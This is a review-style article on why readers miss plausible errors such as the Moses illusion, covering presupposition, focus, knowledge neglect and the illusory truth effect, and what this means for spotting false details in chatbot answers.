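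Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011) compared obvious errors, such as a record shop owner who wanted to sell more letters, with subtle ones, such as a trial in which the victim received a ten-year sentence. Obvious errors produced an N400. Subtle errors produced only a positive wave around 800 milliseconds, which Sanford and colleagues linked to a conscious judgement. If people registered subtle errors early and then failed to report them, one would expect at least a small N400. The absence of one suggests that a word with a good general fit passes the first stage of comprehension as if it were correct, although the brain may register an error in ways that this measure doesn't pick up.

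However, Qian and colleagues (2018) found that in garden-path sentences, the word that ruled out the first reading produced an equally large P600 whether or not participants later answered the question correctly. Participants also spent no longer on that part of the sentence when they later answered correctly. Those who misunderstood the sentence had evidently met the problem and worked on it as hard as everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they misunderstood because they made less effort.

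The two results are compatible if how much readers work out depends on the kind of problem. Readers can hardly fail to notice when the grammar of a garden-path sentence stops working, even if they repair it badly. But a statement that a victim received a prison sentence is grammatical, so they can read it without noticing the error. Most false details in fluent text also appear in grammatical sentences, so readers can miss them in the same way.

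Brain responses to sentences with reversed roles are harder to interpret. Ferreira and Patson describe an experiment by Van Herten and colleagues (2005) in which people read about a fox that shot a poacher. The readers showed a P600 but no N400, as though they had first understood that the poacher shot the fox and then noticed that this conflicted with the grammar. However, in *(Mis)interpretations of implausible passive sentences pattern with N400 amplitudes*, Rabovsky, Matsuki and McRae found that misreadings of implausible passives did vary with the N400. The N400, which comes before the P600, may reflect the meaning the reader first arrives at, right or wrong. If so, a small N400 can't show that the reader understood the sentence.

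Evidence from eye movements is also mixed. Ferreira and Patson report that readers accepted ungrammatical sentences such as "While Katie fixed the car hit a fire hydrant" about a third of the time, but their eyes tended to return to "fixed the car", the source of the problem. Slattery and colleagues (2013) tracked eye movements over pairs of sentences and found that readers built a detailed grammatical structure for a garden-path sentence. Readers still slowed down when the next sentence contradicted their initial misreading, which suggests that the misreading had persisted even though their analysis was largely successful.

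### Are readers correcting a slip?

Noisy-channel theories offer a rival account, in which readers who seem careless are making a sensible inference. Speakers and writers make mistakes, so any sentence may differ from what was meant, and readers try to work out the intended meaning. Ferreira and Patson mention someone who says they left the briefcase in their cigar. A listener who took this literally would misunderstand. Ferreira and Yang (2019), in *The Problem of Comprehension in Psycholinguistics*, compare this process to a built-in auto-correct.

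Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013) developed the idea with Bayes' rule. If *m* is a possible message and *w* the words on the page, then:

P(*m* | *w*) ∝ P(*m*) × P(*w* | *m*)

The first factor on the right is how likely someone is to mean *m* in the first place. The second is how likely a person who meant *m* is to produce these words, allowing for slips.

Read literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle receives the daughter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that readers think a writer is 1,000 times as likely to mean that the daughter receives the candle as to mean the literal version, and that a writer who means this drops the word "to" once in 500 sentences. The odds in favour of a slip are then 1,000 × 1/500, or 2 to 1, so a rational reader will give the corrected version a probability of about 67%. If the text comes from a careful editor who drops "to"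 only once in 10,000 sentences, the odds fall to 1 to 10 and the probability to about 9%.

The two theories make different predictions about the same sentence. On the noisy-channel account, readers should correct it more often when the surrounding text is full of typing errors, and should keep correcting it however much time they have, because a slip remains the best explanation. If they are only taking a shortcut to the plausible meaning, typing errors elsewhere should make little difference, while extra time or a pointed question should lead them to the literal meaning. Gibson and colleagues found that people departed from the literal meaning more often when the other sentences contained more errors. They did so less often when the other sentences described more strange events, as a rational reader also should.

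This is strong evidence that readers take account of how reliable the wording is, but it doesn't show that all misreadings are corrections. Someone who answers that Anna dressed the baby is not repairing a slip, because the sentence has a sensible literal meaning. The effect of expected questions on how people read the sentence about the maid and the princess also fits good-enough processing better, since changing the questions doesn't change what the writer probably meant. If readers do correct the Ark question, Reder and Kusbit's results imply that they do it too quickly to notice.

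When a writer uses odd wording on purpose, readers who mentally correct it miss the meaning. Ferreira and Yang give an example from the film *There's Something About Mary*. A man admires his married friend's home, and the friend, who is less happy than he seems, replies, "Each day is better than the next." Most people hear a cheerful remark, but the line literally means that his life is getting worse.

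A false detail from a language model creates the same problem. When a friend says Moses and means Noah, correcting the name recovers what they meant, but there may be no correct version behind a model's false name, and later sentences may build on it. A reader who silently substitutes the right name keeps a true belief but misses a sign that the rest of the answer needs checking. Readers can also misread a true but surprising statement by changing it to something more familiar. This is an inference from the theory, since Gibson and colleagues tested people on single sentences with slips of grammar.

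### What makes people look more closely

In a conference poster, *A drift-diffusion decomposition of conditions that underlie shallow “good enough” processing*, O Leary, Omori-Hoffe and colleagues (2025) examined when listeners rely on plausibility. They played sentences to 32 adults and asked about the meaning. Some of the sentences had their roles reversed to make them implausible. Listeners relied on the plausible meaning more often when the instructions stressed speed over accuracy, or when the sound was degraded. A noisy-channel account predicts the effect of degraded sound, since unclear speech gives listeners more reason to doubt the words. The effect of stressing speed fits more naturally with good-enough processing.

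To see how these influences work, O Leary and colleagues used a drift-diffusion model. It assumes that evidence for each of two answers builds up unevenly over time, and that the person responds when the balance reaches a threshold. In a simple version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*va*))

Here *v* is the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, and *a* is the amount of evidence the listener requires. Suppose *v* is 1.5 for a plausible sentence and 0.5 for an implausible one (again, invented values). A careful listener with an *a* of 1.5 will understand about 99% of the plausible sentences and 82% of the implausible ones. If the listener hurries and lowers *a* to 0.5, the figures fall to 82% and 62%.

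In the experiment, the instructions affected only how much evidence listeners required, while plausibility affected only how fast that evidence built up. A second experiment with 64 adults and clear speech gave the same main results. So it seems that people can choose to wait for more evidence, but it will still build up more slowly when a sentence is implausible.

These listeners heard single sentences and knew that a question about the meaning would follow. Someone skimming a long answer from a chatbot has less reason to wait for evidence about any one detail. In the decision model, greater care may not help if an impostor fits so well that the evidence favours accepting it. In that case *v* is negative, and a higher threshold makes the wrong response more likely.

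## Are false claims easier to miss when they are taken for granted?

Whether readers question a wrong name may depend on its role in the sentence as well as on how well it fits. "Moses took the animals on the Ark" and "After Moses took the animals on the Ark, the rain began" contain the same mistake. In the first sentence, the mistake is part of the assertion, which is what the writer is telling the reader. In the second, the writer asserts only when the rain began, and the part about Moses is a presupposition, something the writer treats as already accepted by the reader.

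Negating a sentence denies what it asserts but usually leaves what it presupposes in place. "Moses did not take the animals on the Ark" denies that he took them, while "The rain did not begin after Moses took the animals on the Ark" still implies that he did. A reader who objects to the presupposition can't just say "no", and has to stop and say that it was Noah. Similarly, anyone who answers "two" to the Ark question goes along with the claim that Moses took some animals.

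Linguists use the word "trigger" for an expression that introduces a presupposition. Common triggers include:

| Trigger | Example | What the writer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | Moses's Ark was made of wood | Moses had an Ark |
| "After" clause | After Moses built the Ark, the rain began | Moses built the Ark |
| Factive verb, such as "realise" | People realised that Moses had saved the animals | Moses had saved the animals |
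| Relative clause | Moses, who built the Ark, lived to a great age | Moses built the Ark |

A relative clause between commas may not belong on this list. It often tells readers something new, so many linguists treat it as a side remark rather than a true presupposition. Like a presupposition, though, it remains implied when the rest of the sentence is denied. Someone who says it isn't true that Moses, who built the Ark, lived to a great age still implies that Moses built the Ark.

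### How readers accept a claim that nobody made

People often presuppose things their listeners don't know. *Presupposition* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025) mentions a speaker who apologises for being late because they had to take their cat to the vet. A listener who has never heard of the cat normally doesn't object, but silently adds its existence to what the two of them agree on, which is called accommodation. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, the listener has to accept the claim for the purposes of the conversation but need not believe it.

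Accommodation saves time because people don't have to announce that they have a cat before mentioning it. It also lets a claim enter the conversation without anyone examining it. *Recalling presupposed information* (Masia et al., 2023) cites the linguist Kai von Fintel's view that hearers assume a presupposition is true instead of checking.

A listener who knows nothing about the cat has no knowledge that contradicts the new claim, whereas the reader of the Ark sentence already knows the story. For that reader, "After Moses took the animals on the Ark" is more like an instruction to recall something familiar, and a partial match is enough to find it. A presupposition could therefore hide an error by getting readers to accept a claim they know nothing about. It could also get them to recall the right story without comparing the details, and only this second process produces a semantic illusion.

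### Errors in the less important part of a sentence

In an experiment by Baker (1985), college students read a passage about what Ronald Reagan did "as governor of Montana". Most knew that he had been governor of California. When told to underline anything hard to understand, 24% noticed the error, compared with 51% when warned that some passages would conflict with what they knew.

The phrase about Montana only helps to introduce the sentence's main point, which is that Reagan invited legislators to his home. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, tested whether this kind of placement hides errors. They wrote pairs of sentences with the same false fact in either the main clause or a relative clause between commas. For example:

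- Main clause: "Hieroglyphics, which is a kind of picture writing, is usually associated with the Russians."
- Relative clause: "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing."

In the first experiment, 32 students listened to 64 sentences and judged each one true or false. On average, they caught 89% of the errors in main clauses (16.00 out of 18) and 81% of those in relative clauses (14.59 out of 18). The same students heard both kinds of sentence, so a generally suspicious student would have caught more errors in both. About two-thirds of the sentences were false, which must have kept the students alert, and Baker and Wagner expected a larger difference in ordinary reading.

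The second experiment was closer to ordinary reading. Sixty-three students read 20 paragraphs of about 95 words each at their own pace, rereading if they liked, and underlined anything false. They then took a multiple-choice test of whether they knew the relevant facts. Among the errors they knew enough to catch, students found 80% of those in main clauses and 69% of those in relative clauses.

When Baker and Wagner later asked students which version of each fact had appeared in the text, the students recognised about 90% of the false details, whether or not they had appeared in relative clauses. Choosing from three options is an easy test, but the result shows that students had taken in the words at some level and still not judged them false.

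Brédart and Modolo (1988) found a larger difference with French statements that put one part of the sentence in focus, presenting it as the main news. "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" focuses on the name, while "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark" focuses on the number. Büttner lists an illusion rate of 9.2% when the wrong name was in focus and 34.1% when another part of the sentence was.

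These two sentences also differ in grammar, and the second is somewhat harder to work out. Brédart and Docquier (1989), in *The Moses illusion*, therefore kept the grammar constant and put either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. The results were similar:

| Experiment | Errors missed in the prominent part | Errors missed elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brédart and Modolo | 9.2% | 34.1% |
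| Brédart and Docquier | 13.5% | 31.7% |
| Baker and Wagner, spoken sentences | 11% | 19% |
| Baker and Wagner, paragraphs | 20% | 31% |

The capitals may also have made readers more suspicious of whichever word was marked, as they did in Kamas and colleagues' experiments. Sturt and colleagues used only wording to create focus and found a similar effect when readers had to notice that Jamie's "cider" had been changed to "beer".

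### Is it presupposition, focus or position?

A detail that the writer takes for granted is usually also outside the sentence's focus, and it often comes early in the sentence. Any of these three properties could be the reason readers miss an error in it.

An error's position in the sentence seems to matter least. In Baker and Wagner's spoken sentences, the main clause always came last, so students might have remembered its errors better. In the paragraph experiment, a second group read versions that joined the two facts with "and", making neither less important than the other, as in "Hieroglyphics is usually associated with the Russians and is a kind of picture writing". Students caught 78% of the errors in the first half and 79% of those in the second. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues found the same with Dutch statements. In Büttner's table, the illusion rate for close impostors is 25.3% at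 the start of the statement and 24.2% at the end.

Presupposition is harder to separate from focus. Giunta and colleagues argue that Brédart and Modolo, like Hornby (1974) before them, tested focus rather than presupposition. Hornby's participants heard a sentence such as "It is the girl that is riding the bicycle" and then glimpsed a picture. They were more likely to overlook a scooter in place of the bicycle than a boy in place of the girl. But the sentence presents the girl as new information and the bicycle as background, so focus alone could explain the result.

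To separate the two, Giunta and colleagues showed 86 Italian speakers a short cartoon about a cat in a bathroom. Participants then heard sentences about it and answered "true", "false" or "I don't know". There were no combs in the cartoon, but a participant might hear one of these (in Italian, with the stress on the words in capitals):

- Presupposed, out of focus: "The CAT did not like the combs."
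- Presupposed, in focus: "The cat did not like the COMBS."
- Asserted: "There were COMBS, and the cat didn't like THEM."

A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. For definite descriptions such as "the combs", presupposing the error rather than asserting it lowered the average score by 0.33 when the error was out of focus and by 0.31 when it was in focus. A drop of 0.33 would result if about 16 in every 100 people switched from "false" to "true", or if 33 switched from "false" to "I don't know". Errors in "when" clauses showed a similar pattern, although people found those harder to judge even when they were asserted.

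This experiment is the best evidence that presupposition matters apart from focus, but it is weaker evidence that focus doesn't matter. Each participant judged only six critical sentences, and the margin of error on each comparison is about 0.22, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of focus. The asserted version also gives the combs their own clause, which makes it simpler to judge as well as more direct. Participants checked the sentences against a cartoon they had just watched, which is not the same as checking them against general knowledge.

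Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) found the opposite effect using passages in which one sentence contradicted the one before. A passage might describe fluctuations in political opinion and then mention stability. People noticed the contradiction more often when the second sentence took the stability for granted by calling it "this stability". Baker and Wagner explain that "this" makes readers look back for what it refers to, where they find the fluctuations instead. Nothing in Baker and Wagner's own sentences prompted readers to recall what they knew about hieroglyphics. So taking a claim for granted can make an error easier to notice when the wording directs readers to the sentence that contradicts it.

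### Some presuppositions are too odd to accept

Readers don't accommodate every false presupposition. They object when asked how many animals Nixon took on the Ark, although the question takes his role for granted just as the Moses version does. A presupposition can make a plausible error harder to notice, but it doesn't seem to hide one that fits the context badly.

Barton and Sanford's question about where to bury the survivors of a crash supports this. It takes for granted that burying them makes sense. In Büttner's table, which covers four wordings of the question, between 26% and 46% of people objected when the survivors came from an air crash, and between 73% and 93% when they came from a bicycle crash. The presupposition is the same in both cases, but it fits a bicycle crash less well.

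In a separate experiment, Barton and Sanford also varied how explicitly the question indicated that the people were alive. When it mentioned "survivors", 60% objected to burying them, but only 17.5% objected when it described the people as injured, wounded or maimed. Those words imply that a person is alive without drawing attention to it. Adding a word that stated it, as in "surviving injured", raised the figure to 66%.

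But stating the fact didn't always help. Only 23% objected to burying the "surviving dead", a contradiction in terms. The word "dead" fits a question about burial perfectly, which is apparently why most readers missed the conflict with "surviving". Good fit and presupposition probably work together, with fit determining how much a reader will overlook and presupposition giving them less reason to check.

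### What happens after a reader accepts the claim

Listeners may remember a claim they have accommodated as true, even though in theory they can accommodate it without believing it. Loftus and Zanni (1975) showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them "Did you see the broken headlight?" and others "Did you see a broken headlight?" There was no broken headlight, but people who heard "the" were more likely to say they had seen one. The comparison is unusually clean because the questions differ by a single word. However, the study tested memory for a film, and viewers could reasonably have taken the questioner's "the" as evidence that the headlight was there.

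Giunta and colleagues tested their participants again after a week, this time with every false claim asserted. People who had first heard an error in a "when" clause did worse than those who had first heard it asserted, by 0.24 when it had been out of focus and 0.22 when it had been in focus. For definite descriptions, the drop was 0.18 out of focus, which was not statistically reliable, and almost nothing in focus. They take this to mean that focus affects later memory for some presupposition triggers and not others. But the difference between in-focus and out-of-focus definite descriptions wasn't reliable either, so the safer conclusion is that a presupposed error can still mislead people a week later.

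Writers who want to persuade can presuppose a claim instead of asserting it. Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, argues that assertions put people on guard because they are open attempts to change their minds, whereas a presupposed claim feels partly like their own. He reports that implicit wording used to convey doubtful claims makes up 21% of the political speeches in one collection of texts and 0.08% of the university lessons. Analysts had to judge which claims were doubtful, and they counted vague expressions and hints as well as presuppositions, so the contrast is more informative than the exact percentages. Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, tested advertisements and political statements experimentally. As the title indicates, the persuasive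 advantage depends on whether people accept the presupposed claim.

It is less clear that readers process presuppositions more shallowly than assertions. Lombardi Vallauri acknowledges that recordings of brain activity show that presuppositions take more effort to process. He suggests that people use this effort to fit the claim into the conversation and have less left for judging it. That is possible, but if both low and high effort count as signs of poor checking, measurements of effort can't test the theory.

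*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* (Leivada, Mitrofanova and Westergaard, 2021) has little bearing on presupposition, because its test sentences have faulty grammar and contain no false fact for the reader to recall. In the study, 276 Greek speakers judged sentences such as "More people have been to London than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. Bilinguals rejected 56% of such sentences and monolinguals 39%, but the bilinguals were slower on all sentences, so the result may reflect a more careful approach to sentences in general. The bilinguals had also all moved abroad as adults, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

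### When the false claim comes from the user

People can build a false claim into a question they ask a chatbot. For example, they might ask why Moses took two animals of each kind. A language model could point out that it was Noah, answer about Noah without mentioning the mistake, or write several paragraphs in which Moses loads the Ark. In the last case, the model repeats the user's mistake in fluent prose, probably as background to other points. The user accepted the claim when they typed it, so they seem unlikely to object to it now. If they really believe it was Moses, though, this is not a semantic illusion, because that requires missing an error despite knowing the correct answer.

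Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle false presuppositions using *Cancer-Myth*, a set of 585 questions about cancer that contain them. Someone might ask, for example, how to prepare for the end of life, wrongly assuming that no treatment exists for the patient's condition. On the strictest scoring, none of the models tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected the false claim more than 30% of the time.

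The researchers chose questions that were difficult for models, so that figure doesn't mean that chatbots accept 70% of the false claims people bring to them. The three models named also date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better. A score based only on false premises doesn't count false alarms, so a model that disputed every patient's question would get full marks.

*Cancer-Myth* measures what models write, and doesn't show whether readers notice the errors in it. There seems to be no published experiment comparing how many readers catch the same false detail in a generated answer when it is asserted and when it is presupposed. The detection figures all come from sentences and short paragraphs that experimenters wrote. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect in generated text, because the grammar is the same, but its size is unknown.

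### Turning presuppositions into assertions

Here is a short invented answer in the style of a chatbot, with one false detail:

> After Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1928, more than ten years passed before doctors could use it widely. Howard Florey's Oxford team, which purified the drug, began treating patients in 1941. Florey realised that British factories could not make enough, and American companies began large-scale production.

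Pasteur is a close impostor for Alexander Fleming. He is famous for his work on microbes, and he appears in an "after" clause next to the correct date. The sentence is about the delay, so a reader who wants to know how long it took has no need to think about who made the discovery. One can rewrite the answer so that each claim has a sentence of its own:

1. Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin.
2. The discovery took place in 1928.
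3. More than ten years then passed before doctors could use penicillin widely.
4. A team at Oxford purified the drug.
5. Howard Florey led the team.
6. The team began treating patients in 1941.
7. British factories could not make enough penicillin.
8. Florey realised this.
9. American companies began large-scale production.

The list still contains presuppositions. "Howard Florey led the team" presupposes a team, but the line before it now states that there was one, and a reader can check that line first. The false claim about Pasteur is now the whole point of a sentence. If the laboratory results apply here, readers who know about Fleming should miss it 8 to 25 percentage points less often. The lower figure comes from Baker and Wagner's spoken sentences and the higher from Brédart and Modolo's statements. But the text is clumsy, and readers have nine claims to consider, eight of them true.

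## Why does knowing the right answer not protect the reader?

Breaking an answer into single claims isolates the false one, but the reader still has to compare "Louis Pasteur discovered penicillin" with what they know about Fleming. Readers can know the right answer and still miss the error, which Marsh and Umanath (2014) call knowledge neglect. This can happen because having a fact in memory doesn't guarantee using it. To understand the sentence about Pasteur, a reader needs to know what penicillin is and roughly who Pasteur was, but doesn't need to recall who discovered penicillin. Reading for meaning therefore gives them no particular reason to recall it.

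In *Fact or Fake?*, an article for general readers, Fazio gives the example of a question that asks which museum houses Michelangelo's portrait of the Mona Lisa. A reader can answer "the Louvre" without knowing that Leonardo painted it. She reports that Duke University undergraduates missed 41% of the errors in questions like this, counting only errors for which they could later supply the correct fact. She thinks people don't search their memory for contradictions because they assume that most of what they read is true.

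### When errors are common

People may search for contradictions only when they have a reason to. Consistent with this, Bottoms and colleagues found that participants caught more errors when distorted questions were more common, although they still missed many. So whether someone uses a fact doesn't depend only on how well they know it. However, some of the improvement may have come from extra suspicion, as in the experiments of Kamas and colleagues.

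Participants who missed an error were also more likely to use it later to answer a general-knowledge question. When that question is used to check whether they knew the right answer, someone who knew it before reading the error can be counted as not knowing it. Bottoms and colleagues therefore think the usual analysis probably underestimates the illusion.

Figures from Umanath, Dolan and Marsh (2014) give an idea of how large the underestimate might be. Young adults answered 74% of check questions correctly when they had seen nothing about the fact earlier in the session, and 66% when they had already read a distorted question about it. Suppose someone reads 100 distorted questions, knows 74 of the facts beforehand and passes the check on 66 of them. If they missed 40% of the errors in those 66 questions, they missed about 26. If they also missed the errors in all eight questions about facts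 they had known but got wrong on the check, their true miss rate is 34 out of 74, or 46% rather than 40%. They probably caught some of those eight errors, so the real gap is likely to be smaller.

It is hard to compare errors that people missed with errors they caught, because people probably miss more errors about facts they know less firmly, and they would be more likely to get those facts wrong later anyway. To rule this out, researchers must measure what people know before they read the errors.

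### How an error in a story becomes an answer

In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked participants general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, gave them stories that contained errors, such as a statement that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, participants repeated errors from the stories in reply to questions they had originally answered correctly. This happened even when they had given the correct answer with the highest level of confidence, so weak knowledge can't easily explain the result.

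More surprisingly, the stories misled people as much about facts they had known as about facts they hadn't. A reader who knows about Edison could notice the error in the story, or could still answer "Edison" when asked later. If the effect is the same size with or without that knowledge, neither can have helped much. But stories may be a special case, because readers expect an author to make things up. Readers would have more reason to object to an error in an encyclopedia article, but they would also expect fewer errors there, so it isn't clear whether the article would mislead them less.

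Someone who answers "Franklin" hasn't necessarily forgotten Edison. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016) write in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep* that the true and false versions can both remain in memory and compete. The figures from Umanath, Dolan and Marsh suggest that the true version usually wins, since young adults' correct answers fell only from 74% to 66% after a distorted question, a loss of about one in ten. These figures don't show whether the lost answers had gone from memory or had only lost out to the more recent false version.

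It is also unclear how long such errors last. The two-week delay came before participants read the stories, so it doesn't measure how long the errors lasted afterwards. Giunta and colleagues found that a false detail could still mislead people after a week, but the detail contradicted a cartoon they had watched rather than something they had long known.

Rereading the correct fact beforehand can protect people from picking up an error, but recalling it does not (Mullet, Umanath and Marsh, 2014, *Recent Study, but Not Retrieval, of Knowledge Protects Against Learning Errors*). This fits the story experiment, whose participants had recalled the right answers two weeks earlier and still picked up the errors.

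People may not realise that they learned the error recently. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes research in which people misremembered repeated information as something they had known all along. A reader who misremembered a false detail in this way would have no reason to check its source.

### Repetition makes known falsehoods more believable

People can answer a question or follow a story without judging whether each detail is true. Research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones, tests whether knowledge protects people better when judging truth is the whole task. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements, perhaps rating how interesting each one is. Later they judge the truth of a second list, which repeats some of the statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for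 an illusory truth effect* notes that the effect appears in people aged 5 to 80 and with material including trivia, news headlines, rumours and marketing claims.

The usual explanation is processing fluency. People find a statement easier to read the second time and take the ease as a sign that it is true. Psychologists long assumed that people do this only when they don't know the answer, so many experiments used obscure statements, such as the true claim that starfish have no brains.

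Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition raised belief in false statements even when participants knew the correct fact. They tested both well-known and obscure facts, using published norms and a multiple-choice test at the end of the study to tell them apart. For example, Fazio writes that people who know Einstein proposed the theory of relativity are more likely to accept a statement crediting Newton when they read it a second time. Most of them may still reject it, so the result doesn't mean that one repetition replaces Einstein with Newton in anyone's mind.

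### Does knowledge or fluency come first?

To find out how this happens, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues compared two multinomial models. A model of this kind splits a judgement into a series of steps and estimates the probability of each. The knowledge-first model has these steps:

1. With probability *K*, the reader retrieves the relevant fact and judges the statement correctly.
2. If not, then with probability *F* they rely on fluency and answer "true".
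3. If they do neither, they guess, and say "true" with probability *G*.

The fluency-first model swaps steps 1 and 2, so the reader looks for the fact only when they haven't already relied on fluency. The two orders give different probabilities of accepting a false statement:

Knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

Fluency first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

If a reader can retrieve every fact, *K* is 1. In the knowledge-first model, this reader never accepts a false statement, however often they have seen it. In the fluency-first model, they accept it with probability *F*, because they sometimes answer before looking for the fact.

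The models also predict different effects of repetition on accuracy, if we measure accuracy as the proportion of true statements people accept minus the proportion of false statements they accept. In the knowledge-first model, this difference is always *K*, so repetition makes people more likely to say "true" but no worse at telling true statements from false ones. In the fluency-first model, the difference is (1 − *F*) × *K*, which shrinks as repetition increases *F*.

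Only the fluency-first model fitted the 2015 data well. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, then tested both models in three experiments with 170, 208 and 240 German speakers. They told participants roughly what share of the statements was true, and in the last two experiments also paid participants for correct answers. The fluency-first model fitted the data from all three experiments, while the original knowledge-first model fitted only the data from the first.

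The table shows where it failed. It covers the well-known facts in the third experiment, for the group who had heard that three in four statements were true. The predictions come from putting Schmidt and Heck's estimates into the formulas.

| Statement | Accepted by participants | Knowledge first | Fluency first | Knowledge first, revised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True, new | 81% | 80% | 82% | 82% |
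| True, repeated | 87% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| False, new | 29% | 29% | 26% | 31% |
| False, repeated | 44% | 36% | 46% | 39% |

The original knowledge-first model predicts responses well except for repeated false statements, which people accepted considerably more often than it predicted. Schmidt and Heck doubted its assumption that people know true and false statements equally well, so they revised the model, and the last column comes from that revised version. Most people can see that the Mediterranean isn't the largest ocean, but a statement naming the Atlantic is harder to reject, even though the same fact contradicts both.

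If people recognise fewer of the false statements, they have to guess about more of them. In this model, repetition affects only guesses and never overrides a fact that someone has retrieved, so false statements gain more from repetition than true ones. With this change, the knowledge-first model also fits the 2015 data. The estimate of *K* for well-known facts is 0.68 when the statement is true and 0.26 when it is false.

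So the conclusion that people neglect facts they could have retrieved is less secure than it looked in 2015. Schmidt and Heck still cautiously favour the fluency-first model, which did better on every comparison in their third experiment. But the revised model did better in the first two when they allowed for differences between individuals. It also passed the strict rejection test they had chosen in advance, though it would have failed the more common 5% test in the second and third experiments. They also used an earlier sample's answers, 89% of which were right, to decide which facts were well known, so some of their own participants will not have known them.

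Another problem with calling *F* fluency is that it varied with people's expectations. In the third experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of *F* for repeated statements was 0.08 in the group who expected a quarter of the statements to be true and 0.26 in the group who expected three quarters. Hearing that most statements are true shouldn't make any one of them easier to read, but it could make people more willing to count familiarity in a statement's favour, in which case *F* partly measures trust.

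### Does it work for absurd claims?

Repetition can affect judgements about very simple facts. Fazio reports that Vanderbilt undergraduates were more likely to believe statements contradicting kindergarten science when those statements were repeated, such as one calling the underground part of a plant the stem. In Schmidt and Heck's data, repetition raised acceptance of false statements by 9 to 10 percentage points, averaged over the six groups, and the rise was almost the same for well-known and obscure facts.

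Researchers disagree about whether this holds for highly implausible claims. Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019) concluded that repetition has an equal effect on plausible and implausible statements, but Schmidt and Heck cite Aktepe and Heck (2025) for the opposing view. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as an equal effect. Suppose each statement gives people some feeling of truth, which varies along a normal curve, and that repetition always strengthens it by 0.3 standard deviations, a number invented for this example. Repetition would then raise acceptance of one claim from 50% to 62%, but acceptance of a much less plausible claim only from 1% to 2%. The first effect is much larger in percentage points, although repetition strengthened the feeling of truth equally in both cases.

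Most experiments on repetition measure only truth ratings, and a truth rating isn't quite a belief. Someone who moves a statement from "definitely false" to "probably false" may never act on the difference. *Illusory implications* makes the stronger claim in its subtitle that incidental exposure to ideas "can induce beliefs".

### Older readers miss more errors and keep the right answer

People who know more facts don't always miss fewer errors. In a study by Umanath, Dolan and Marsh, older participants fell for the Moses illusion more often than younger ones, although they knew more of the answers (84% against 74% for facts that hadn't come up earlier in the session).

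However, missing an error did not affect the older adults' later memory, and after reading a distorted question, they were more likely than young adults to answer the later question correctly.

This is good evidence that noticing an error and resisting it afterwards are different abilities. The older readers' knowledge did little to help them notice a wrong name when a question took it for granted, but a direct question made them look for the right name, and they found it. Reading distorted questions still lowered the older group's score on the knowledge check from 84% to 77%, about as much as it lowered the young adults' score. This doesn't contradict the finding that older readers were less suggestible, because a lower score can include blanks and unrelated mistakes as well as answers that repeat the false name.

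Age seems to have a similar effect when people judge whether statements are true. Schmidt and Heck describe a study by Brashier, Umanath and colleagues (2017) in which older adults relied more on their knowledge and resisted the effect of repetition on statements they knew were false. This fits the knowledge-first model. People may not all follow the same order, and Schmidt and Heck suggest testing whether each model describes some people better than others.

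### A defect, or the price of a good memory?

Marsh and colleagues argue that these errors come from the same processes that normally keep people's knowledge accurate. People are biased towards believing what they read because most of it is true. They treat ease of reading as a sign of truth because it usually is one. They also accept a rough match with memory because checking every detail against everything they know would take too much effort. On this view, removing the errors would make ordinary reading slower or less reliable.

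*Illusory implications* describes a more pessimistic view from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in which people begin by believing any idea they entertain and must later "unbelieve" the false ones. People who were too busy or distracted to do so would continue to believe false ideas.

Signal detection theory gives the more forgiving view some support. Suppose one detail in ten is false, and a reader has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, close to that of Speckmann and Unkelbach's students. With a neutral threshold, this reader would judge 69% of details correctly. Someone who never questioned anything would be right about 90% of them. The best threshold is:

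c = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*p* × *R*)] / d′

Here *p* is the proportion of details that are false, and *R* is how many times worse it is to miss an error than to question a correct detail. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best value of c is 2.2. A reader with that threshold would catch fewer than 5% of the errors and still get the best possible score.

The formula also implies that readers become more suspicious as errors become more common, and Bottoms and colleagues' participants did. Readers who couldn't use their knowledge at all wouldn't adjust this way. The title of Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, likewise implies that people can apply what they know if they think about accuracy from the start.

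But readers don't adjust fully. Half the questions in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment were distorted, so if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best threshold would have been neutral (c = 0). The students' c was 0.76, which would have suited a test with about a third of its questions distorted. The discrepancy is modest, and perhaps reasonable given that the students didn't know how many distorted questions to expect.

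The stronger objection is that a reader who misses an error may later remember it, give it as an answer and even think they always knew it. Counting each miss once leaves out these later effects. Marsh and colleagues' argument could also be used to excuse any mistake, since the process behind it nearly always does something useful too. To show that loose checking is worthwhile, researchers would have to measure how much time and how many false alarms stricter checking adds, and compare that with the harm from the errors it prevents.

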